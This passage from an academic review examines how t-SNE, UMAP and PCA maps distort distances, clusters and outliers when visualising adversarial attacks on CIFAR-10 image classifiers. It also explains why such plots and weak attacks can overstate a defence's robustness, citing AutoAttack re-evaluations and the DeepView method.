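Middle layers can still contain information about an attacked image's true class. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-18 with APGD at 8/255, which reduced its accuracy to 4.9%. Their method flags suspicious images and reclassifies them by a vote of three middle layers, based on the nearest class means. This raised accuracy to 46.1%. But they chose those layers for their accuracy on attacked images and report no attack aimed at the method itself, so the result does not show that the network is robust. Yun and colleagues did attack their own layer-based detector. When it was set to flag 5% of clean images, the attacks fooled the network and escaped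 detection 77% to 79% of the time.

The layer at which an attack becomes visible probably also depends on the attack. In the master's thesis *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Rezaei (2026) measured how much of an image's activation lies in the directions that a layer's weights amplify least. In wide residual networks, this measure helped detect APGD attacks but worked less well for Square, which searches at random without gradients, and for FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Valentim and colleagues used only versions of APGD. Images from an attack that stops at the boundary, such as FAB or CW, might well separate from the clean images later in the network, or less completely.

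## How the maps distort distances, clusters and outliers

t-SNE and UMAP distort the sizes of clusters, the gaps between them and the positions of unusual points. Researchers now understand many of the causes, which makes it easier to predict how a map could mislead someone who is studying an attack. Some distortions make an attack look stronger than it is, and others hide what it did.

### Cluster sizes and gaps

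In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on small artificial data sets whose shapes they knew. One data set had two round clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other. The maps showed them at about the same size because t-SNE adjusts to local density, expanding dense clusters and contracting sparse ones. A lack of room cannot explain this, since the data were already two-dimensional.

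Attacked automobile images that look evenly spread among the trucks on the map may form a tight cluster in the original high-dimensional space. Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because images that an attack scatters widely in that space can look like a compact cluster on the map.

The gaps between clusters are no more reliable. Wattenberg and colleagues also tried three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 gave a good sense of the spacing, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. Once two clusters are much farther apart than the widths of the bell curves, the affinities between them are practically zero, so moving them five times farther apart changes almost nothing. An attack that crosses a wide gap on a map has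 therefore not necessarily moved an image farther than one that crosses a narrow gap.

A map that shows one group surrounding another can also mislead. In a third example, two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions had the same centre, but one was 50 times more tightly packed. At perplexity 30, the map put the small group inside the large one but made it far too big. At perplexity 50, the outer points formed a ring because they were all about equally far from the inner group. Valentim and colleagues also used a perplexity of 50 for the map in which attacked points encircled clean ones after DENSER's last convolution. That pattern may mean only that the attacked images were more scattered than the clean ones.

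People read distances poorly from all kinds of plots, including those made with PCA, the usual recommendation for comparing distances. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, gave 60 participants scatterplots of eight data sets, each reduced with twelve methods. When participants tried to select the cluster nearest to a highlighted one, on average only 32% of the points they selected belonged to the right cluster. This figure was 29% when they looked for the densest cluster and 69% when they only had to find clusters. In the nearest-cluster task, this figure was 44% with UMAP and 39% with PCA, but participants selected more of the right cluster's points with PCA, 74% on average compared with 54% with UMAP.

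### Different activations, the same map

t-SNE can also exaggerate how well the activations separate into clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that its maps stay the same if every squared distance grows by the same constant $C$. The reason is that the constant becomes a common factor in the affinities and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_j^2+C)/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_k^2+C)/2\sigma^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma^2}\,e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma^2}\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\sigma^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

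This holds at every width $\sigma$, so the search for the right perplexity also ends at the same width as before. In the earlier example of a point with three neighbours, the squared distances were 1, 4 and 9. Adding 100 to each gives:

| Neighbour | Distance before | Distance after | Affinity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ | 0.952 |
| Second | 2 | $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.20$ | 0.047 |
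| Third | 3 | $\sqrt{109} \approx 10.44$ | 0.0003 |

The third neighbour was three times as far away as the first but is now only 4% farther away. t-SNE still gives the first neighbour 95% of the weight.

Such data can exist if there are enough dimensions. One way to construct them is to move each image a distance of $\sqrt{C/2}$ along its own new direction, perpendicular to everything else. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two images then grows by $C/2 + C/2 = C$.

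To measure how well clusters separate, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. It compares a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$:

$$S = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A silhouette score near 1 means that the clusters are far apart for their size, and a score near 0 means that they hardly separate. If all the distances within a cluster are 2 and all the distances to the next one are 8, the score is 0.75. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 10.2 and 12.8, and the score falls to 0.20. The general theorem is that for any clustered data set and any factor between 0 and 1, there is a second data set with exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but with the silhouette score multiplied by that factor.

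Bergam and colleagues built such a second data set from measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker, but its t-SNE map was essentially indistinguishable from the original. UMAP does not have the exact invariance, but its maps of the two data sets also looked alike, except for the positions of the clusters.

A plot can therefore show a wide gap between the airplanes and the ships even if the two classes barely separate in the activations. An attack that moves images across this gap appears to move them far, though it may have only slightly changed their distances from the two classes. The order of the neighbours stays the same, because adding a constant to all squared distances cannot change which one is smallest. This distortion thus affects claims about how far apart two classes are, but not claims about which class an attacked image is nearest to.

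The exact construction could require 18,551 dimensions for a map of 18,552 images, but the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 has only 512. Adding independent random noise to the 512 activations approximates the construction, because it increases every squared distance by about the same amount, but the increase varies by about 6% from pair to pair. An average increase of 100 would therefore vary by about 6, enough to reorder neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. Real activations probably cannot reach the theorem's extremes, though milder versions remain possible. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE still gave similar maps for strongly and weakly separated data when they first reduced the data with PCA, a common step that breaks the exact invariance.

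The invariance also explains how tiny changes in the data can rearrange a whole map. Any two data sets with the same number of points become almost the same if we shrink all their squared distances until the differences are tiny and then add 1 to each. Every distance is then close to 1, but each data set keeps its original map. With 200 points and changes of at most 1% to the squared distances, t-SNE and UMAP both produced strikingly different pictures.

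This instability probably doesn't affect the separation between the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a late layer, because images of the same class are much closer together than images of different classes. Within a class, the distances may be closer to equal, since the images can differ in many directions. A tiny change in the activations could then move an attacked image from one side of the ship cluster to the other on the map. So if images from two attacks appear on opposite sides of a cluster in separate t-SNE maps, this is weak evidence that the attacks differ.

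### A small shift that looks like a change of class

Suppose an attack moves an image steadily from the airplanes towards the ships. Its point also moves steadily on a PCA plot, but on a t-SNE map it can stay with the airplanes for almost half the way and then jump to the ships.

Liu, Ma and Zhong demonstrate such jumps in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They freeze a finished map, add one new point and move only that point to minimize the t-SNE loss. This approximates a full run well if one extra point hardly affects the others. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding a point and rerunning t-SNE from the old positions changed the rest of the map by only about 4% relative to its overall size.

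For the main demonstration, they drew 500 points from two overlapping clusters in a plane, with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$, and slid a new point along the line between the centres:

$$x(t) = t\,c_1 + (1-t)\,c_2$$

As $t$ rose from 0.47 to 0.48, a shift of 1% of the distance between the centres, the new point's best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other.

Liu, Ma and Zhong explain the jump by calculating the force on the new point. Put the centres of two distant clusters at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ on the map. Let the new point's affinity be $p_0 + \varepsilon$ to each member of the first cluster and $p_0 - \varepsilon$ to each member of the second. If the new point is at position $y$, near the middle, the force on it is roughly proportional to

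$$p_0\,(y_\parallel - y_\perp) + \varepsilon\,\theta$$

where $y_\parallel$ is the part of $y$ along the line between the clusters and $y_\perp$ is the part at right angles to it. The minus sign means that the force pulls the point onto the line. The plus sign on $y_\parallel$ means that it pushes the point along the line, away from the middle. The middle is therefore like the centre of a saddle: a ball can balance there, but the slightest preference $\varepsilon$ for one cluster makes it roll down to that side.

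The distortion matters most for attacks that stop near a decision boundary, such as Carlini-Wagner. Two versions of such an attack might move an airplane image to almost the same place, but a joint map could show one result among the airplanes and the other among the ships. A reader would conclude that the first attack had failed and the second had succeeded completely. Even when the map puts the image on the correct side of the boundary, it gives little sign that the image is close to it.

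The maps also distort ordinary images. Liu, Ma and Zhong mapped 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found that t-SNE put ambiguous images into well-separated clusters, even though the network's probabilities for them were divided between classes.

PCA has no such jumps, and neither does parametric UMAP, because the usual kind of neural network computes a continuous function. That function can still be steep, so a small change in the input may move a point a long way. The saddle calculation also applies only to a single new point. If an attack leaves several hundred images near the same border, they may be one another's nearest neighbours and stay between the two clusters. That could be why many of Steinberg and Munro's attacked airplanes lay between the airplanes and the birds.

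### False clusters and two warning scores

A low perplexity can make t-SNE show small clusters that do not exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the t-SNE map showed dramatic clusters, while at 30 the points were spread almost evenly. They argue that the second map is more accurate than any linear projection could be, because points in such a cloud lie close to the surface of a sphere, with roughly equal spaces between them.

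The frozen map helps explain the false clusters. At low perplexity, the loss for the new point has many local minima. When Liu, Ma and Zhong moved the point steadily through the data, it moved unevenly on the map because it kept getting stuck in these minima. On a map of attacked images, the automobiles might form six small clumps for this reason alone, and a reader might mistake them for six different ways the attack works. A quick check is to raise the perplexity and see whether the clumps remain.

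Liu, Ma and Zhong also propose a score for finding such fractures. The singularity score uses the 2 by 2 matrix $H_i$ of second derivatives of the loss with respect to point $i$'s position:

$$\text{singularity}_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(H_i)}$$

The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction where it rises least. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change in the activations can move the point far in that direction, and the score is high. If the loss is steep in every direction, the same change moves the point only a little, and the score is low.

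When the perplexity is too low, high scores are scattered randomly across the map. At a suitable perplexity, they are mostly at the edges of clusters. The recommended procedure is to average the highest 5% of scores at each perplexity and choose a perplexity near the point where this average stops falling quickly. Much larger perplexities can merge real clusters.

The perturbation score is meant for the larger jumps between clusters. It measures how far a point moves on the frozen map when its activations change by a moderate amount:

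$$\text{perturbation}_i = \max_{e \,\in\, \{\pm e_1, \pm e_2, \pm e_3\}} \|f_i(h_i + \lambda e) - z_i\|$$

Here $h_i$ is the image's activation vector, $z_i$ is its position on the map, and $f_i$ gives its best position after the change. The directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the first three principal components of the data, and the user chooses the length $\lambda$. Liu, Ma and Zhong used a length of 2 for CIFAR-10 activations and found that lengths of 1 and 3 gave high scores to mostly the same points.

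The singularity score is much faster to compute than the perturbation score. On a MacBook Air, computing the singularity scores for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images took 15.9 seconds. An exact perturbation score took 35.2 seconds per image, or about two days for all 5,000. An approximation reduced this to 7.1 seconds per image. Scoring only the points at the edges of clusters, where most high scores occur, reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per image, or about 40 minutes for the whole map.

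In one comparison, t-SNE wrongly split a rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points into two pieces. The perturbation scores were high along the split, while two other diagnostic methods, EMBEDR and scDEED, marked most of the map as unreliable. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a newer software package that searches for similar breaks by finding points that are close in the original data but far apart on the map.

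An attack need not move images along any of the first three principal components, so a low perturbation score does not guarantee that an attacked image's position is reliable. A more relevant test would replace $\lambda e$ with the change the attack caused, then repeat the test with that change made slightly smaller and slightly larger. If the point jumps to another cluster when the change shrinks by a few percent, its position on the original map is not good evidence of a decisive attack.

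### Unusual images drawn into clusters

Even if an attack produces activations unlike those of any clean image, t-SNE can show the attacked images as outliers only to a limited extent. Bergam and colleagues define the outlier number of a point as the width of the widest empty strip that separates it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if that diameter is less than 1). They prove that, for any data and any perplexity, once t-SNE has converged, no point on the map can have an outlier number above 3.266 plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of points grows.

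The limit comes from averaging affinities, which guarantees that an image's $p_{ij}$ add up to at least $1/(2n)$. Suppose the other points on a large map span a diameter $D$, and the image's point is $4D$ away from all of them. Its affinities on the map, $q_{ij}$, then add up to at most about $1/(16n)$, an eighth of that minimum. Attraction is much stronger than repulsion, so the point moves inwards.

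In practice, t-SNE rarely gave a point an outlier number above 0.2, and it sometimes put outliers in the middle of the other points. When Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the others, while PCA kept most of them separate from the rest.

The additive invariance makes outliers still harder to recognise. Suppose an attack moves an image's activations among those of the ships and also pushes them far in a direction in which the clean images do not vary. By Pythagoras, the push adds the same amount to the image's squared distance from every clean image. If its affinities are computed over the clean images alone, they are the same as they would have been without the push. The map can therefore show the attacked image as an ordinary ship, even though its activations are far from those of any real ship.

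In a similar case, Liu, Ma and Zhong mapped 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 texture photographs with a perplexity of 100, and some textures landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In the full activations, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so they belonged less clearly to the clusters than the map suggested.

The perturbation scores identified many of the misplaced textures, with an average AUC of 0.75 across the three clusters. Two standard methods for detecting unusual data did worse, with AUCs of 0.698 and 0.410, where guessing would give 0.5. The scores are useful as a warning, but they miss too many misplaced textures to serve as a filter.

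This experiment did not include attacked images, so it is an inference that t-SNE would treat them the same way. Absorption might be even more common with attacked images, because an iterated attack pushes the activations towards a particular wrong class. POP-2 would not expose the problem, because an absorbed image still counts as a match if it lands in the class the network predicted.

### Central points that break up a joint map

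t-SNE largely suppresses points that are too far out, but it can overreact to points near the centre. In the extreme case from Bergam and colleagues, the one added point that destroyed the map lay at the mean of 400 others, which they had drawn from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. It hardly changed the PCA plot.

This happens because, when points scatter independently in many dimensions, the squared distance between two of them is about twice the squared distance from either one to the mean. A point at the mean is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. Much of the affinity that would otherwise hold each cluster together goes to this central point instead, especially at lower perplexities. At a perplexity of 1, all of it does, and the maps of clustered and unclustered data can become indistinguishable.

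In a more realistic test, Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with each article represented by 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points made by averaging random articles with the centres of large groups cut the silhouette score of the five topics on the map by about half. Adding 1,100 outliers far from the articles did not cause a similar drop. UMAP was less sensitive to a single central point, but several such points could still substantially change the shapes of its clusters.

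Attacked images might have a similar effect on a joint map if they gathered between the classes. In the idealised network with ten equally spaced class means of length 1, the midpoint between two means is at a squared distance of 5/9 from each. If clean images scatter independently around their class mean at a typical distance $s$, the squared distance between two clean images of the same class is about $2s^2$, and the squared distance from a clean image to a point exactly at the midpoint is about $s^2 + 5/9$. The midpoint is nearer only if $s$ is greater than about 0.75, which would mean very loose clusters.

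An attacked image probably also keeps some of the individual variation of its clean version, which makes it a less effective central point than an average. The danger therefore seems small in the penultimate layer of a well-trained network, but it may be greater in earlier layers, where the classes overlap. If the clean clusters lose their shape when a researcher adds attacked images to a map, it is worth checking whether a few images have become the nearest neighbours of many others. Otherwise, a reader might conclude that the attack changed how the network represents clean images, which is impossible because their activations stay the same.

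### The case for the maps

Clusters on a map can still be meaningful. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, show that if the data contain sufficiently well-separated round clusters, t-SNE will separate them on the map. Real data do not always meet these conditions, and t-SNE sometimes fails to show clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues' own theorems address the reverse question of whether clusters on the map imply clusters in the data.

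The additive invariance also helps filter out noise. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE removes most of it. Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances between points became more alike, but the t-SNE map looked much the same. A method that preserved all distances would have made the two groups much harder to see. However, filtering out noise can also make a weak pattern look identical to a strong one.

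The fiercest dispute about these maps is in biology, where researchers use them to plot the gene activity of individual cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that the distortions make the maps counterproductive even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to sharing fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours.

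Chari and Pachter also combined cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, and measured how well the two kinds mixed. Depending on how the data were processed, the UMAP map either made cells that were well mixed in the full data look more separate, or made cells that were separate in the full data look well mixed. A joint map of clean and attacked images could likewise make the two groups look separate when they are mixed, or mixed when they are separate. Chari and Pachter also placed evenly distributed random points on a UMAP map fitted to real cells, and the points took on a structure like that of the cells. This is a good reason to be careful with out-of-sample placement.

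Chari and Pachter also built Picasso, a method that forces data into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant-shaped plot did as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a plot preserves distances between classes and the spread within them.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected to the two measures used, because both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. When they instead predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the plot, the predictions were over 90% accurate for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more of the exact neighbours, over 15% compared with less than 5%, although no method kept 40%.

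The cell types in these data came from clustering, which might have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

The defence is convincing for class membership and fits Steinberg and Munro's results, in which t-SNE and UMAP preserved the class of BIM images far better than PCA did. It is much less helpful for individual images. If a map keeps only a minority of exact neighbours, we can infer little from which ship lies beside an attacked airplane.

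The clusters also had much higher silhouette scores on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full data. Lause and colleagues see this as a sign that distances in high-dimensional data are often not worth preserving. But the scores would also rise if the maps exaggerate weak clusters, as the additive invariance allows. Both interpretations can be right, because the classes may be real even though the gaps between them are too wide. The exaggeration matters more to someone studying attacks than to a biologist looking for cell types, because the width of the gap affects how impressive the attack looks.

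Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using map positions for further calculations. They disagree about whether to use the maps to explore data. Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses, as long as these are then tested on the full data. de Bodt and colleagues also defend this use and give examples from their own work, such as maps of scientific abstracts that revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers, but they acknowledge that a misleading visual impression can be hard to overcome.

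### When outliers do stand out

Some experts recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding outliers despite the limit on outlier numbers. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) strongly criticise how researchers use the two methods, but they list outlier identification among the tasks the methods suit. They reason that methods which separate neighbours from non-neighbours should also separate outliers from clusters, and they cite the user study by Xia and colleagues as evidence.

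That study did not directly test how well people find outliers. Its four tasks were finding clusters, identifying the cluster that contains a highlighted point, comparing distances and comparing densities. The second task is the closest to finding outliers, because Xia and colleagues chose to highlight points near the boundaries of their clusters. UMAP and t-SNE had the highest precision in this task, at 85.8% and 85.1%. This result shows that people can assign borderline points to the right cluster, but not whether they can spot points that belong to no cluster, because every highlighted point belonged to a labelled class. The researchers had also chosen data sets whose clusters at least one of the methods could separate visually.

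Still, the theorem allows visible outliers. It limits how far a point can be from the others relative to the size of the whole map, and a point can stand out at a small fraction of that distance. An outlier number of 0.2, for example, means an easily visible empty strip a fifth as wide as the rest of the map. But the theorem does not guarantee even that much separation, and the distance on the map does not show how extreme the outlier really is.

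UMAP also separates outliers more easily when they form a group of similar images. In *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024), 100 chest X-rays mixed in with X-rays of fingers formed their own cluster. Each chest X-ray had enough others to fill its list of nearest neighbours, so few links tied the group to the fingers. A single chest X-ray would have had only fingers as neighbours, and UMAP would have had to attach it to some of them.

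t-SNE can absorb outliers into existing clusters even when there are many of them. Bergam and colleagues generated 1,100 outliers for the BBC articles by adding large random vectors to the mean of the data, so each lay in a different direction. In high dimensions, two such points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the centre. The outliers' nearest neighbours were therefore mostly real articles, and t-SNE placed them in the articles' clusters.

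Attacked automobile images can form a separate cluster on a joint map if their activations reach the same unfamiliar region. If the activations each move in a different direction, the map could place all of the images among the trucks, even if their activations are just as far from those of any clean truck.

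## Plots offered as evidence that a defence works

Researchers can also use a plot of attacked images to argue for a defence. If the images leave their class's cluster in an ordinary network but stay inside it in a defended one, the defended network looks robust. Even if the plot is accurate for those images, it doesn't establish robustness, because a robust network must withstand every perturbation within the budget, including untried ones. At least one defence presented with such a plot later lost almost all its robust accuracy to stronger attacks.

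### A loss that pushes classes apart

Mustafa and colleagues attribute adversarial examples mainly to classes lying too close together in the hidden activations. Their defence gives each class a trainable centre and adds a "prototype conformity loss" to ordinary training. For images with activations $f_i$ and true classes $y_i$, class centres $c_j$ and $k$ classes, the loss is

$$L_{PC} = \sum_i \Big\{ \|f_i - c_{y_i}\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y_i} \big( \|f_i - c_j\| + \|c_{y_i} - c_j\| \big) \Big\}$$

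The first term pulls each image towards its own class centre. The other two have a minus sign, so training increases the image's distance from the other centres and the distances between the centres. For example, if an image is 1 unit from its own centre and 10 from each of the others, and the centres are 10 apart, it contributes $1 - (10 + 10) = -19$ to the loss. The network applies this loss at several layers, using small side branches that first reduce each layer's activations to fewer dimensions.

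The paper's opening figure shows the intended effect on a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, each with its PGD-attacked copy. With ordinary training, the attack moves the ship's point and the network classifies it as an automobile. With the new loss, the point stays in the ship region and the network still classifies it as a ship.

A plot of one image is very little evidence that a defence works. By the paper's own figures, between 30% and 51% of the images that the defended network classified correctly also survived PGD, depending on the variant, so the choice of image determines whether the plot shows the defence working or failing.

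The best-known result, 46.7% robust accuracy against PGD at a budget of 0.03, belongs to a variant that combines the new loss with adversarial training on PGD images. Without adversarial training, the figure was 27.2%. The code page by Mustafa and colleagues lists a third set of numbers, and an independent test used a fourth network:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack and budget | Robust accuracy |
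|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, new loss only | 90.45% | PGD, 0.03 | 27.2% |
| Paper, new loss and PGD training | 91.89% | PGD, 0.03 | 46.7% |
| Code page, new loss | 89.55% | PGD, budget not given | 31.10% |
| Public network in the independent test | 89.16% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0.28% |

### The independent test

The last row comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack because many defences had looked strong only against badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings: APGD with cross-entropy loss; APGD with the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification; and Square, which uses random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

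APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point it has found.

The public network by Mustafa and colleagues kept 0.28% robust accuracy, compared with the reported figure of 32.32% that Croce and Hein list. The perturbation budgets are comparable because 8/255 (about 0.0314) is only 5% larger than 0.03, and Mustafa and colleagues give the same results under both labels. The networks may differ, however. Croce and Hein warn in the notes to their published code, *AutoAttack* (2020), that a reported figure may come from a subset of the test images or from a different network trained with the same defence. The clean accuracy and reported figure are close to those on the defence's code page, where adversarial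 training has separate scripts, so the tested network was almost certainly trained with the new loss alone.

The test therefore undermines the 27.2% result but does not directly refute the 46.7% one, and the RobustBench leaderboard has no separate entry for the adversarially trained variant. There are some reasons to expect that the 46.7% figure would also drop a lot under the same test. In Croce and Hein's main comparison at 8/255, all six CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracy above 90% lost between 15 and 40 points of their reported robust accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points, which could mean that the training attack was weak. This is only a guess, because the much larger Bartoldson network combines high clean accuracy with high robust accuracy.

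A defence by Pang and colleagues trains a network's activations to gather around fixed, evenly spaced class centres. Croce and Hein tested one version without adversarial training and one with it. The version without it had a robust accuracy of 0.00%, compared with a reported 31.4%, and the version with it had 43.48%, compared with a reported 55.0%. This suggests that adversarial training provided nearly all the robustness, although the two networks also differed in depth. A standard adversarially trained network with no special arrangement of the classes scored 44.04%.

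RobustBench also lists ClusTR, another defence based on clustering, with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Clustering the classes doesn't necessarily make a network weaker, though. A metric-learning defence by Mao and colleagues, which shapes the distances between activations and also uses adversarial training, had 47.41% robust accuracy, compared with the 50.03% reported.

### Attacked images depend on the attack

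No projection could have warned readers about the result for Mustafa and colleagues' network. A plot can include only the attacked images that the chosen attack found, and different attacks on the same network can find very different ones. These are robust accuracies from Croce and Hein for three defended CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255:

| Attack | Mustafa and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
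|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.16% | 93.52% | 93.79% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 8.16% | 89.48% | 2.06% |
| APGD, logits ratio | 1.13% | 0.00% | 0.53% |
| FAB | 0.71% | 0.00% | 58.13% |
| Square | 33.91% | 35.82% | 71.43% |
| All four | 0.28% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

If a researcher plots the Pang network's activations after APGD with cross-entropy loss, nearly all the points for images that the network classified correctly before the attack will probably stay in their own clusters, because about 96% of those images are still classified correctly. When the attack uses the logits ratio as its loss instead, the network misclassifies all of them, yet the plots for both attacks could place every point accurately.

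Running several attacks helps, but the choice of attacks still matters. On the Chan network, FAB and Square leave most images correctly classified, while either form of APGD fools the network on almost all of them. A successful attack can also produce a plot that makes the defence look effective, because images from FAB, like those from Carlini-Wagner, may end up just across the decision boundary and appear close to their original cluster.

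The cross-entropy attack can fail for a reason that has little to do with robustness. If the network gives class $i$ the score $s_i$ and the probability $p_i$, the gradient that the attack follows is

$$\nabla_x J = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x s_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x s_i$$

When the network is extremely confident in the true class $y$, $p_y is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, so every term is nearly 0. If the true class leads another by 100, the other class has a probability of at most about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent accurately. The computer may round the whole gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged.

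Croce and Hein demonstrated this with a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had very little effect. Dividing all the class scores by a constant made PGD much more effective without changing any of the network's decisions. In the full evaluation, at a budget of 0.031, the network's accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 40.22% under all four attacks combined.

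The difference of logits ratio avoids the problem of scale:

$$DLR = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i \neq y} s_i}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 12 and the next two score 7 and 2, the loss is $-5/10 = -0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives $-500/1000$, which is also $-0.5$.

The scale of a network's class scores can also make plots misleading. Multiplying the penultimate activations and the biases in the final layer by 100 multiplies every class score by 100, so no prediction changes. A PCA plot of the clean images keeps its shape, and t-SNE's affinities stay the same because the method adjusts its kernel widths to the distances. But a cross-entropy attack might move images out of their clusters in the original network and fail in the rescaled one. The plots would then make the rescaled network look more robust,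 even though both networks make identical decisions on every possible image.

### Wide gaps do not limit an attack

The gaps between clean clusters cannot establish robustness either. The distance from an image's activations $h(x)$ to the border with class $j$ is

$$m_j = \frac{(w_y - w_j) \cdot h(x) + b_y - b_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|}$$

An attack can make the network prefer class $j$ if some perturbation $\delta$ within the budget moves the activations farther than this towards the border:

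$$\max_{\delta \in S} \frac{(w_j - w_y) \cdot \big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big)}{\|w_y - w_j\|} > m_j$$

At best, a plot of clean images contains information about $m_j$. It does not show the left-hand side, which depends on how strongly the network reacts to small changes in the image. If the border is 10 units away and the best attack can move the activations by 2, the image is safe. If training moves the border to 100 units away but makes the network so sensitive that an attack can move the activations by 150, the image is no longer safe, even though the clusters are much farther apart.

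One of Mustafa and colleagues' own propositions also makes robustness depend on how far an attack can move a point, but their loss measures only the distances between clean activations and class centres. In the earlier example, multiplying all the activations and centres by ten lowers the image's contribution from $-19$ to $-190$. The loss thus rewards larger activations even when an attack's movements grow by the same factor. Weight decay or limited training time may limit this growth, but the published results don't show whether it happened. Adversarial training deals with the left-hand side more directly.

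t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, but correcting this would not solve the problem. Even an exact 512-dimensional record of the clean activations would leave the attack's reach unknown.

### DeepView

A plot could instead try to show the network's decisions directly. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) describes a method that colours the background of a map by the class the network predicts there. The method projects the input images, not their hidden activations, so its maps cannot show where an attack moves those activations.

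Plain distances between images are a poor basis for such a map, because two photographs of ships can differ greatly in their pixels. DeepView therefore uses a distance that grows where the network's predictions change. It draws a straight line between two images $x$ and $x'$, takes evenly spaced points $p_0, \ldots, p_n$ along it, and adds up the changes from each point to the next:

$$d(x,x') \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ (1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)) + \lambda\, \|p_{i-1} - p_i\| \big]$$

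Here $f$ gives the network's class probabilities, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the pixels count. Schulz and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.65$, the largest value that did not noticeably worsen the grouping by predicted class.

Points along the line can reveal changes in prediction that comparing only the two ends would miss. Suppose the network assigns probability 1 to "ship" for both $x$ and $x'$, but probability 1 to "car" for the image halfway between them. Comparing only the ends would give a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0. With the halfway point included, each half contributes $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or 0.83, so the total is 1.67 before weighting. DeepView can therefore separate two groups of ships if the network predicts another class between them.

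UMAP turns these distances into a map, with 30 neighbours per image. To colour the background, DeepView lays a fine grid over the map and creates an artificial image for each grid position $z$:

$$\pi^{-1}(z) = \sum_i \frac{w_i(z)/\sigma_i}{\sum_j w_j(z)/\sigma_j}\,\theta_i$$

The method fits the reference images $\theta_i$ so that positions on the map convert back to roughly the right pictures. The weight $w_i(z)$ is larger for reference points near $z$, so each artificial image is a blend that resembles the images around it. The network's prediction for the blend determines the background colour, and its certainty determines the colour's intensity.

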